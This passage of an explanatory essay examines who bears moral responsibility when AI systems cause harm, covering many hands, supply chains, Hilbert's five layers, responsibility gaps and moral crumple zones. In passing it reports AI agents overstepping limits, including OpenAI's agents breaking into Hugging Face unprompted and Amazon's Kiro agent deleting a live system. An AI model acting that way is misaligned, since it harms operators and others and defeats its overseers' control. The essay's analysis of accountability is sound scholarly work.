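A stricter test, under which a party is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome, would excuse even more people. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with two factories that each hold enough pollutant to do the damage and decide at the same time whether to dump it. Neither can guarantee clean water, because the other might dump. If the damage occurs, neither is responsible under this test, even if only one of them dumped, which leaves a responsibility gap. One proposed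 repair is to go up a level and identify, roughly, who could have prevented a situation in which nobody was responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking whether this closes the gap is computationally hard, and harder with each level added. The repair resembles Thompson's question about who designed the organisation.

The NESS test does not rank the causes it finds, so the three parties who left out a safeguard count equally as causes. To rank them, an investigator needs to know what each had a duty to do, what each knew, and how easily each could have acted.

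### A release that most managers opposed

Blame can also be hard to assign within a single firm, even when everyone votes honestly and the minutes are complete. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use voting puzzles to argue that a group can reach a judgement that most of its members reject. In an AI version of such a puzzle, three managers agree that their firm should release a product only if its testing and safeguards are both adequate, and they vote on each condition.

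| | Is the testing adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Would this person release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Because each condition wins a majority, the firm releases the product. Suppose the safeguards then fail and a customer is hurt. Every manager's vote was necessary for the release, since each condition passed by a single vote. Beth was right about the safeguards, but her vote on testing helped put the product on the market. Carla was wrong about the safeguards but would have stopped the release for another reason. Amir was wrong about the safeguards and wanted the release, so he is the most natural person to blame, but only if his judgement was careless. If he relied on a competent report that turned out to be mistaken, he may have done nothing wrong.

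Whether the managers knew the count matters more. If all three saw it, Beth and Carla could have pointed out that two of them opposed the release, and their silence is a failing. If they filled in separate forms and an assistant combined the results, neither had any reason to speak up, and an investigator would turn to whoever set up the procedure.

A direct vote on the release would have stopped it, but the firm would then have been on record as finding both the testing and the safeguards adequate while refusing a release that required only those two things. An organisation that has to give consistent reasons for what it does cannot always follow the majority on every question. List and Pettit conclude that its judgements can differ from those of its members, and that it can be an agent in its own right. It faces choices that matter morally, can weigh reasons through its procedures, and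 controls what its staff do in its name. They argue that if we refuse to hold it responsible, no one will be responsible for some serious wrongs, and people will have an incentive to organise themselves to bring this about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* identifies two main objections to holding groups morally responsible. The first is that groups cannot form intentions and so do not really act, and the second is that they cannot be blameworthy in the way moral responsibility requires. Ludwig develops the first, arguing that all collective action consists of individuals contributing to an event, so a firm is not an agent and cannot ultimately bear moral responsibility. He adds that we should not separate responsibility from the means of changing the behaviour we blame, since a firm changes its behaviour only when people in it change theirs.

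Thompson doubts that it matters much in practice whether a firm is a moral agent. A court can fine it, and the public can condemn it, either way. He objects to holding only the firm responsible. The voting case supports him more than it first appears to, because it leaves the firm as the sole candidate for blame only if every vote was reasonable, nobody who opposed the release knew the count, and nobody could have been expected to notice the flaw in the procedure. Those conditions can all hold, but an investigator should check each one before concluding that the company was at fault and no one in it was.

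### When control and knowledge sit in different firms

Unlike a firm, a supply chain as a whole has no procedure for making decisions. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people who all fail to act has no responsibility beyond that of its members, because no cooperation or other relationship holds it together. AI suppliers are not quite a random collection, since contracts link many of them. But the data supplier, the model developer and the hospital never decide together whether the triage tool is safe, so blaming "the supply chain" does not assign responsibility to anyone in particular.

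Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described this difficulty in 2023, calling the limit of what one firm can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". Reed and colleagues build on this work and on Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that accountability makes sense only where the same party has both knowledge and control. In AI, different parties tend to hold each. For example, the firms that adapt models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, but work closer to where the harm occurs.

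The division of labour also affects what engineers regard as their job. In a study also published in 2023, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, many of whom did not think the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were theirs to answer. People who built one module of a larger system tended to see the system's ethics as work for whoever came before or after them. If a developer never asks how hospitals will use its model because it regards that as the hospitals' business, it is partly responsible for its own ignorance, which makes that ignorance a weaker excuse.

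Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that different inputs to an AI system can lead to the same output, so an investigator often cannot trace a bad output to a single source. Outputs from one system also become training data for others. The man's low ranking would look the same whether it came from the general model, the adapting firm's changes, or both. Hopkins and colleagues also argue that people are responsible for how such chains are structured. People set them up through deals and contracts, and could have required better records. Contracts are a good place for an investigator to look, because the industry map by Cen and colleagues omits private deals, as they warn.

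Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The organisation that uses the AI in a regulated activity would remain primarily responsible. In the triage case, that is the hospital, which decided to drop the doctor's check. The adapting firm would also bear a large share, because it set the cut-off and was the only party in a position to test it on patients with slow pulses.

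AI agents that direct other agents lengthen the chain of contributors. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a lead agent that has authority over its sub-agents but little access to their reasoning, while each sub-agent controls its own task without access to the wider context. The paper treats this as a second problem of many hands, on top of the human one, and calls for a record of what each agent delegated and contributed. The comparison with human organisations has limits, because if no agent can be morally responsible, there is no blame to divide among the agents. The record would still help identify the people who chose how the agents would delegate and what they would log.

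### Hilbert's five layers

The most complete recent attempt to order these contributions is *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), by Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis. Hilbert starts from the fact that machine learning cannot begin until somebody specifies a goal, called the objective function. Even in "unsupervised" learning, a researcher chooses what the system should optimise. People then choose the training data, the setting, the prompts and how to respond to complaints. Hilbert concludes that every output is a composite of human intentions, which he sorts into five layers, numbered 0 to 4.

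To see how the layers work, imagine an online pharmacy that runs a health chatbot on another company's model. A woman who takes a blood thinner asks whether she can also take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot tells her that she can, so she takes it and suffers a serious stomach bleed.

| Layer | Whose choices, according to Hilbert | What they choose | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investors and the developer | What the system optimises for | Training rewarded answers that people found helpful and gave no credit for declining to answer |
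| 1. Training and alignment | The developer | Data, architecture, corrections from human feedback | The developer knew that the model sometimes invented medical facts and did not test it on drug combinations |
| 2. Deployment | The provider and deployer | Setting, audience, instructions, safeguards | The pharmacy advertised a health service and removed a step that sent drug questions to a pharmacist |
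| 3. User interaction | The user | The prompt, and any attempt to get round safeguards | The woman asked a plain question |
| 4. Duty of care | Users and the operator | Watching for harm after release and correcting it | The pharmacy had received two complaints about drug advice and left the chatbot running |

Hilbert then asks three questions at each layer. The attribution question is whether the conduct was this party's own, and under what description it was intentional. Nobody intended to recommend ibuprofen to this woman, but the pharmacy intended to answer drug questions without a pharmacist. Hilbert grades such conduct on the legal scale, from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence, and holds a party more responsible the more specifically it intended the output.

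He explains the grading with dice. A manufacturer that makes a one-sided die knows exactly how it will land. One that makes a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not the result, and is responsible for whether those odds were acceptable and whether it warned people about them. A language model is like a die with an astronomical number of sides, so on this view the developer is responsible for how often its model gives dangerous medical advice, and much less for the particular sentence the woman read. Whether that is enough to blame the developer when nobody foresaw the harm is a separate dispute.

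To assess causation, an investigator asks whether the choices at a layer contributed to the harm, whether harm of that kind was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. The pharmacy does badly on this test because it had already built the alternative, a step it then removed. For the developer, the investigator would need evidence that training the model to decline uncertain questions would have worked. The woman did nothing to provoke the answer. If she had tricked the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, much of the responsibility could have shifted to her.

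The apportionment question concerns each party's share, which should be proportional to the answers to the other two. For harms that cannot be divided, Hilbert falls back on joint and several liability, which lets the victim claim the full amount from any one liable party.

Under this framework, the woman bears almost no responsibility, and the pharmacy bears a substantial share at two layers. Hilbert accepts that adequate warnings can move responsibility downstream, so the developer's share would shrink if it had told customers not to use the model for medical advice. His table groups users with operators at the last layer, which suits someone who keeps using a tool after seeing it fail. The two should be separated here because the woman did not know about the complaints.

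The size of the shares is much less certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that of every 10,000 questions about drug combinations, the chatbot answers 200 dangerously. If the pharmacy had kept its referral step, 20 dangerous answers would have reached patients. If the developer had trained the model to decline when unsure, 40 would have. With both precautions, 4 would have, so the two omissions together account for 196.

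The developer's share of the 196 answers depends on which precaution we remove first. If we start with both in place and remove the developer's first, the number rises from 4 to 20, which gives the developer 16 answers, or 8 per cent of the total. If we remove the pharmacy's first, the number rises from 4 to 40, and removing the developer's then raises it to 200, which gives the developer 160 answers, or 82 per cent. The average over the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is 45 per cent for the developer and 55 for the pharmacy. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but the facts don't require it, and it ignores the complaints that only the pharmacy had seen.

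Real investigators would rarely have even these figures. Hilbert points out, using a similar case of medical misinformation, that the causal chain runs through the objective, the training and the deployment but doesn't lead to any specific parameter or setting. He also accepts that the layers are not independent, and that the law divides shares by a rule rather than treating them as exact probabilities. His framework offers no such rule for combining degrees of intention and causal contribution into one number, so two careful people could answer all his questions identically and still disagree on whether the developer's share is 20 or 50 per cent.

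They could also disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Everyone involved could foresee some wrong medical answers, but perhaps only the pharmacy, after the complaints, could foresee wrong answers about blood thinners. Hilbert, who discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, tends to describe risks broadly, which means more developers could be held responsible.

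Judging moral responsibility may not require percentages. Thompson (2004) points out in *The Problem of Many Hands* that we can call one official more responsible than another without implying that degrees of fault match shares of compensation. An investigator could likewise report that the pharmacy is more to blame than the developer, because it removed a working safeguard and ignored two complaints, and leave the percentages to a court that has to divide compensation.

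## Deciding whether anyone is to blame when nobody foresaw the harm

Dividing blame assumes that someone is to blame. Suppose we change the triage case slightly so that the firm tested its tool carefully, the hospital kept the doctor's check, and nobody had reason to suspect that a heart medicine would distort the ranking. The man still ends up in intensive care. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether AI makes such cases common and, if nobody is to blame, what anyone owes the victim.

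### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn while in use cause harms we cannot justly blame on anyone. His reasoning has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it.
2. She controls what a machine does only if she can predict how it will behave.
3. Nobody can predict in detail what a machine will do if it keeps changing its own rules as it learns.
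4. Therefore nobody is responsible when such a machine causes harm through what it has learned.

An ordinary machine's operating manual lets the operator predict what it will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic by trial and error, so its makers have to allow some errors. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait.

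Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a NASA technician steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. A responsibility gap therefore has to be more than an accident without a culprit. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) defines one kind of gap more exactly. It exists when a system that can decide and act, but is not a moral agent, does something for which no one is responsible, although a person who had done the same thing would have been. If a nurse would deserve blame for overlooking the man's medicine, we expect someone behind the tool to deserve blame when the tool misses it.

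### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out the candidates for blame one at a time. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hits the target it selected, perhaps after calculating that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

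The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience can also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as she would when firing long-range artillery that may land off target. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold her responsible for choices she did not control. We could dock the aircraft's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he argues that none of this would punish it unless it could suffer. Sparrow also holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe at least that much to the people we kill. He concludes that armies should not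 use such weapons.

This argument differs from Matthias's in a way that matters for present systems. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer may remain responsible, as with artillery. He thought this was true of the weapons that existed in 2007. He finds a responsibility gap only when a machine makes its own choices in some stronger sense, which he admits he cannot define exactly.

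Sparrow also assumes that if one agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is false even when the agent is a person. A hospital that knowingly lets an unqualified surgeon operate is to blame for the deaths that follow, even though the surgeon made every cut. OpenAI's agents chose to break into Hugging Face without being told to, but this does not excuse anyone at OpenAI who had good reason to stop the run and the power to do it. Sparrow is right that an officer should not bear the whole blame for a massacre she did not order, but she may still deserve some for sending the aircraft.

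### How much foresight blame requires

Matthias's second step requires too much foresight. We regularly blame people for harms they could not predict in detail. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend does not know whether a car is coming, but she is to blame if they crash because she knew that one might be. Similarly, the firm that set the triage cut-off could expect some seriously ill people to be sent home, even though it could not predict which ones.

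In a footnote, Matthias considers the objection that makers can at least predict their machines' behaviour statistically. They might know, for instance, that 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best performance. He answers that such a figure does not guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. But even without a guarantee, a maker who knows how often its machine fails knows what risk it imposes on people and can decide whether that risk is acceptable.

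Knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Surgeons know that some of their patients will die, but we don't blame a surgeon for a death unless she operated carelessly or should not have operated at all. People who foresaw the general kind of harm can't plead ignorance, but the investigator still has to show that somebody took an unreasonable risk.

Even when nobody foresaw the harm, someone may be to blame for deciding to use an unpredictable system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the civilians it kills. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling unpredictable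 lifts without proper warnings, but he calls that "a different point". For an investigator, it is often the main point, because a person had time to think before deciding to sell or use the machine.

Matthias argues more convincingly that there may be no safer alternative. He describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. If a false alarm frightens a healthy patient, it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently. A busy emergency department has more options, including a second check by a doctor. OpenAI had even more, and a firm testing how much damage its agents can do has a strong reason to contain the test as if the result will be bad.

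### Control over a risk

Himmelreich disputes the claim that the commander lacks control, using a fairly demanding definition of control. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if she could give an order that would lead to it in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would occur in none of them without that order. Suppose she orders an autonomous aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. By this definition, she does not control whether it bombs a particular building, since it would have picked another one in a slightly different situation. But she does control whether the aircraft flies at all, and so whether anyone on the ground risks being bombed.

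Himmelreich supports the distinction with the example of a killer who has two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies, yet nobody would accept this as an excuse. Himmelreich concludes that the killer is responsible because he controlled whether one of them would die.

On Himmelreich's account, the commander is responsible for taking the risk but not, strictly speaking, for the particular bombing. He holds that responsibility requires control, and she had no control over that bombing. Other philosophers define control more loosely, or accept that people can be responsible for outcomes that depend partly on luck. The choice between these views makes little difference to an investigator, who can ask the hospital's managers to justify exposing patients to the tool without settling whether they are responsible for this patient's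 sepsis or only for the risk of it.

Himmelreich also uses "responsible" more broadly than Matthias does. In his example, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, and everyone knows the danger. The climber and one ranger die. The commander must answer for her decision, but whether she deserves blame depends on the evidence she had and the duties of her role. Himmelreich shows that somebody usually had enough control to owe an explanation, but not that anybody is at fault.

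Other critics deny the gap on more general grounds. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that AI leaves our established moral and legal ideas fundamentally intact. If that is right, either someone failed to take proper care and is to blame in the ordinary way, or everyone took proper care and the harm is an accident. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), disagrees with both the pessimists who want to halt AI because of the gap and the optimists who want to bridge it. He thinks responsibility involves more than either side assumes. Besides blaming people, we ask them for their reasons and judge what their conduct reveals about them, and we can often do these things when blame would be unfair. That is a good reason not to despair over the gap, but a victim who wants to know who was at fault may find this answer evasive.

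### When everyone took reasonable care

The hardest case for these critics is one in which using the AI was plainly the right decision. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement and been right.

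Lang and colleagues think those who deny the gap have two ways to handle this. They can say that the radiologist followed an accepted standard of care, so nobody did anything wrong and nobody needs to be blamed. Or they can say that somebody is always to blame, and trace the death back to a person, such as the radiologist who chose to defer, even though he did what the evidence recommended.

The first answer seems right about blame. Lang and colleagues worry that it leaves victims with no moral right to restitution, but that doesn't follow, because a society can decide to compensate people for accidents that were nobody's fault. Still, it is hard to call this case an accident. When a careful doctor misses a tumour that any doctor could have missed, we accept it as bad luck, but here the machine missed a tumour that the doctor in the room had correctly identified. A system can outperform people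 on average and still fail in cases that people find easy, and in those cases it will seem that somebody must be to blame even when nobody is.

Before accepting that everyone took care, an investigator should check the error rates for particular groups of patients as well as the average. In an invented example, nurses wrongly send home 50 of every 10,000 patients when working alone, but only 30 when using the tool. Of those 10,000 patients, 200 take medicines that slow the pulse. The nurses wrongly send home 1 of these 200 when working alone and 4 when using the tool.

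| | Patients | Wrongly sent home without the tool | Wrongly sent home with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pulse-slowing medicines | 200 | 1 | 4 |
| All others | 9,800 | 49 | 26 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 30 |

The tool is an improvement overall, but it quadruples the danger for one group. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, would accept some harms for which nobody is to blame, just as we accept that a well-built bridge may occasionally collapse. But they require makers to reduce the total risk and to minimise the risk to each person. A firm that published the total and never looked at the 200 has not met that standard. It would have a much better excuse if it had examined every group that a competent tester would think of and this one was not among them.

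Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that AI has no settled standard of reasonable care, as bridges do. They also reject Simpson and Müller's rule that the failure rate should be as low as is technologically feasible, because it invites engineers to decide for themselves when they have done enough. Courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on professional opinion, partly because it can reflect the profession's own interests. An investigator should likewise decide for herself whether everyone took reasonable care, rather than accept the firm's conclusion, though these objections don't show that there is a responsibility gap whenever standards are unsettled.

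Failing to foresee a harm also stops being an excuse once somebody has reported it. The first hospital to discover that heart medicines mislead the tool may be blameless, but once it has told other hospitals, any that carry on as before are to blame. Most unforeseeable harms are therefore likely to come from the first failures of their kind, provided that somebody reports those failures.

### Tracing a harm back to an intention

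Hilbert claims that every AI output is a composite of human intentions, which seems to rule out any gap in responsibility. He argues that the chain from a human goal to the system's output would break only if a system rewrote its own objectives so completely that nobody could trace them to any human input, and he says no existing system can do this. If one model supplies the reward signal for training another, the chain gets longer, but somebody still set up the arrangement.

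Harm from an AI system can result from a human choice even when nobody intended it. One of Hilbert's examples is a tool that helped decide which American patients received extra care, and that was unintentionally biased against Black patients. The designers had set it to use past healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need. Tracing the bias to that choice shows where the problem began and what to change.

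She has not yet found anyone to blame. Whether the designers were at fault depends on whether they should have realised that spending also reflects who can get treatment, and whether they checked. Almost every accident involving a manufactured object traces back to something a person intended. Somebody designed the bridge that collapsed, and somebody meant to drive the lorry that hit a child who ran into the road. Those intentions were innocent, and they remain so however many of them led to the accident.

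Hilbert partly concedes this, since he accepts that unforeseeable behaviour reduces culpability. Fault depends on the answers to his questions about foreseeability and alternative designs, and tracing an unbroken chain of intention doesn't answer either one. He is also writing mainly about legal liability, which legislatures can impose without fault. He goes too far in saying that when a system develops unexpected behaviour in pursuit of its assigned goal, this "deepens" the responsibility of whoever set the goal. It does so only if that person had some reason to expect such behaviour. A team that gave an agent a test score to maximise in 2020 had much less reason to expect it than a team that did so in June 2026, after its own agents had been caught using the internet without permission.

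Hilbert and Sparrow both compare developers to parents but draw opposite conclusions. Sparrow describes parents whose children have left home, while Hilbert describes a parent who lends the car to a fifteen-year-old. Hilbert's comparison usually suits AI companies better, because they can still test, restrict or withdraw their systems. It fits less well once a company has published a model for anyone to download and change.

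### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has concentrated on blame and neglected other kinds of responsibility that are lost when organisations use AI. They distinguish four gaps, including one in "moral accountability", which they use in the everyday sense of being able to tell another person why you did what you did.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the triage case | What would help |
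|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who meets the conditions for blame | Every party has a valid excuse | Make sure that someone has the knowledge and power to prevent such harms |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | The nurse cannot tell the man why she sent him home | Staff who understand how the tool works and what their own part is |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to a public forum | A contractor set the cut-off, and the public hospital cannot justify it to an inspectorate | Officials who can question the contractor and answer for the result |
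| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | The firm's engineers regard patient safety as the hospital's concern | Clear duties, training and a working culture that takes them seriously |

A remedy for one gap may do little for another. Software that explains its rankings would help the nurse talk to the man, but an explanation after the mistake doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it. Making the firm pay compensation would help the man, but a rich company may find it easier to pay than to change how its engineers work.

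The gaps also affect one another, which makes the first one smaller than it looks. If nobody at the firm foresaw the harm because nobody thought it was their job to ask about patients' medicines, that failure of active responsibility weakens the firm's excuse, though philosophers disagree about how much. Michael Zimmerman's strict condition for culpable ignorance would still excuse engineers who never knew they were doing wrong. According to *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022), George Sher would allow blame if their ignorance came from their own attitudes and habits. On Sher's view, indifference to patients can make an engineer blameworthy even if he never realized he was doing wrong.

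In 2016, John Danaher described a further difficulty, which he called the retribution gap. As Himmelreich summarises it, people want to see someone punished for a serious harm, but with AI there may be no culpable wrongdoer. The gap concerns what people want, which may differ from what anyone deserves. They may then settle for a scapegoat, probably whoever was closest to the machine. Danaher's blog post *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, published by IEET, suggests learning from the legal doctrines that apply to people who direct the acts of others. Those doctrines help when somebody directed the machine to do wrong. If nobody did, the honest course is to tell the public so and explain how investigators reached that conclusion, though this may not satisfy everyone.

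### Whether this is only the problem of many hands

Joan Llorca Albareda argues, in the extended abstract *Uncovering the Gap* (2024) and the full article (2025), that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agent we think an AI system is. If it is a moral agent that can be responsible, we should understand it as part of a responsible collective, much as List and Pettit understand a firm. If it is a moral agent that cannot be responsible, or not a moral agent at all, only the people involved can be responsible, and we face the problem of many hands. On this view, AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training, and puts systems in many more places.

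Most real cases fit this description well. The Hugging Face investigation is largely about who told whom about the message board, which would be a familiar question in any large organisation. But the reduction doesn't cover every case. A hobbyist might build a robot mower alone, train it in her own garden and test it sensibly. The mower might then learn to save power by rolling down a slope, and one day roll into a visitor. Her excuse would be that she could not have foreseen what it would learn. If that excuse is good, nobody is at fault, and knowing how to divide responsibility among many people would not help.

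### Sanctioning the machine

If no person can suitably be held responsible, perhaps the machine could be. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and co-authors at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, proposes treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. It suggests that an AI system could have the duties that make it possible to sanction it, even if it had no vote and no claim to be conscious.

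Leibo and colleagues base their approach on maritime law. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They can do this even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. The AI agent that Leibo and colleagues imagine earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

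Sparrow's objection that machines cannot suffer has little force here, because a ship is sold to compensate the victim, not to hurt the ship. But since the proposal aims at compensation, it does not identify anyone to blame. It also works only if the agent has something worth seizing. Ships are valuable and hard to copy, whereas an agent may hold very little money, and stopping one copy may leave others running. OpenAI missed a checkpoint in its first shutdown, despite having full access to its own systems.

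Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that legal personhood for AI would draw attention away from the people who design and use it. A company might well prefer that its software be sued instead of the company itself. Leibo and colleagues argue for personhood mainly in cases where an agent's owner does not exist or cannot be found, and the proposal is most persuasive there. Even then, somebody released an agent that could keep running without its owner, and requiring whoever releases such an agent to name a successor might be a simpler solution. When the developer is easy to find, as OpenAI is, there is little reason to sue the agent.

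### Taking responsibility without fault

Goetze accepts that nobody may be blameworthy for what an autonomous system does, but argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility for it. He rejects four other proposals as workarounds: legal liability, a new theory of responsibility, blaming the system itself, and enforceable professional standards. He thinks each imposes an answer from above without explaining why these particular people should bear the burden. His own explanation is "moral entanglement". The people who built a system have a special connection to its behaviour because that behaviour came about through their agency. We also already have norms, though rather vague ones, for being responsible in some sense for another's behaviour.

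Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, defends a related view that is more precise about when the duty arises. He holds that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she met the obligation in full. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child purely by bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on. He owes the parents an account of what happened, an acknowledgement of his part in it and perhaps an apology. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing.

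Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, since the engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have had obligations to guard against the harm. He admits that this abundance brings practical difficulties. If everyone who worked on the triage tool owes the man an answer, he could receive a dozen letters that each explain somebody else's part. It would be better for the hospital, which he dealt with directly, to collect the answers and give him one account. It is also unclear who counts as responsible. The lorry driver hit the child himself, but a tester who checked one module two years ago contributed much less directly, so it is less obvious that she caused the harm in the sense Kiener needs. Goetze's idea of entanglement also leaves unclear how remote a contributor can be and still count.

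Lang and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies share the burden by each voluntarily taking some responsibility. This suits a profession with strong norms, but the parties most willing to volunteer may be the individuals who feel worst, while the company with the money and power to correct the tool waits for legal advice. Thompson's warning about leaders who "take responsibility" with little consequence to themselves also applies. An apology from the developer means more if it comes with a corrected tool and a warning to other hospitals.

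These proposals fit cases where everyone took care. They give the victim an explanation and a promise of change without pretending that somebody was at fault. They should therefore come after the investigation. A firm that offers regret before anyone has established the facts may be using blameless responsibility to avoid blame.

### Meaningful human control

The remaining response tries to prevent gaps by design. Campaigners and scholars began to speak of "meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a philosophical theory in 2018. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, a system is under such control if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Both apply to the whole arrangement of people, rules and software.

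Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A triage service that sends more patients home whenever the queue gets long responds to the managers' wish to meet a target, but it fails this condition unless it also responds to how ill the patients are. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person along the chain understands what the system can and cannot do, knows she may have to answer for it, and can act accordingly.

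A system can meet these conditions without someone pressing a button each time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a self-driving car on a dedicated lane with clear signs might meet them without supervision, while a system that reprograms itself in ways its designers can't follow might fail them no matter how many people are watching. OpenAI's arrangements in June 2026 seem to have failed the tracing condition. The company knew about the message board and had the power to stop the run, but nobody has yet shown that any one person had both.

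One objection is that the tracking condition provides no rule for whose reasons should take priority when they conflict. Managers want a short queue, patients want a careful examination, and the firm wants to sell its tool. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend mapping everyone's reasons, which exposes the conflict but does not resolve it. Another objection is that good design cannot eliminate blameless accidents, because a well-informed person with full authority may make a sensible decision that turns out badly.

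The tracing condition is also easy to fake. A hospital can write one nurse's name into a procedure, give her an hour's training and record that a human is in control. If she has forty patients to review and no practical way to overrule the ranking, the culpability gap remains, and the hospital has assigned the blame to the person least able to prevent the harm.

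## Judging the person who was supposed to supervise the system

Organisations often make one person the last check on an automated system. When the system fails, she is usually the easiest person to blame, because people can see what she did or failed to do. To find out whether she deserves the blame, as she sometimes does, an investigator has to establish what she could realistically have done and who set those limits.

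### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame the operator of an automated system who had only limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator can similarly end up absorbing blame, but that this protects the technology and its makers.

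One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they acted on false information in a control room that other people had designed, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

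The technicians who operated the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine largely escaped this kind of blame. Their screens did not show the overdoses, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiries. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, when few people have looked at the design.

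*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a more recent example. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to repair a live system but deleted and rebuilt it instead, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani respond that no human could have prevented it, but that is true only of the moment when Kiro acted. Somebody could have narrowed the permissions beforehand. Amazon could also have extended its two-person approval rule from engineers to agents, though that was hardly the engineer's decision.

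### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. By law, the NTSB does not assign fault.

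| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
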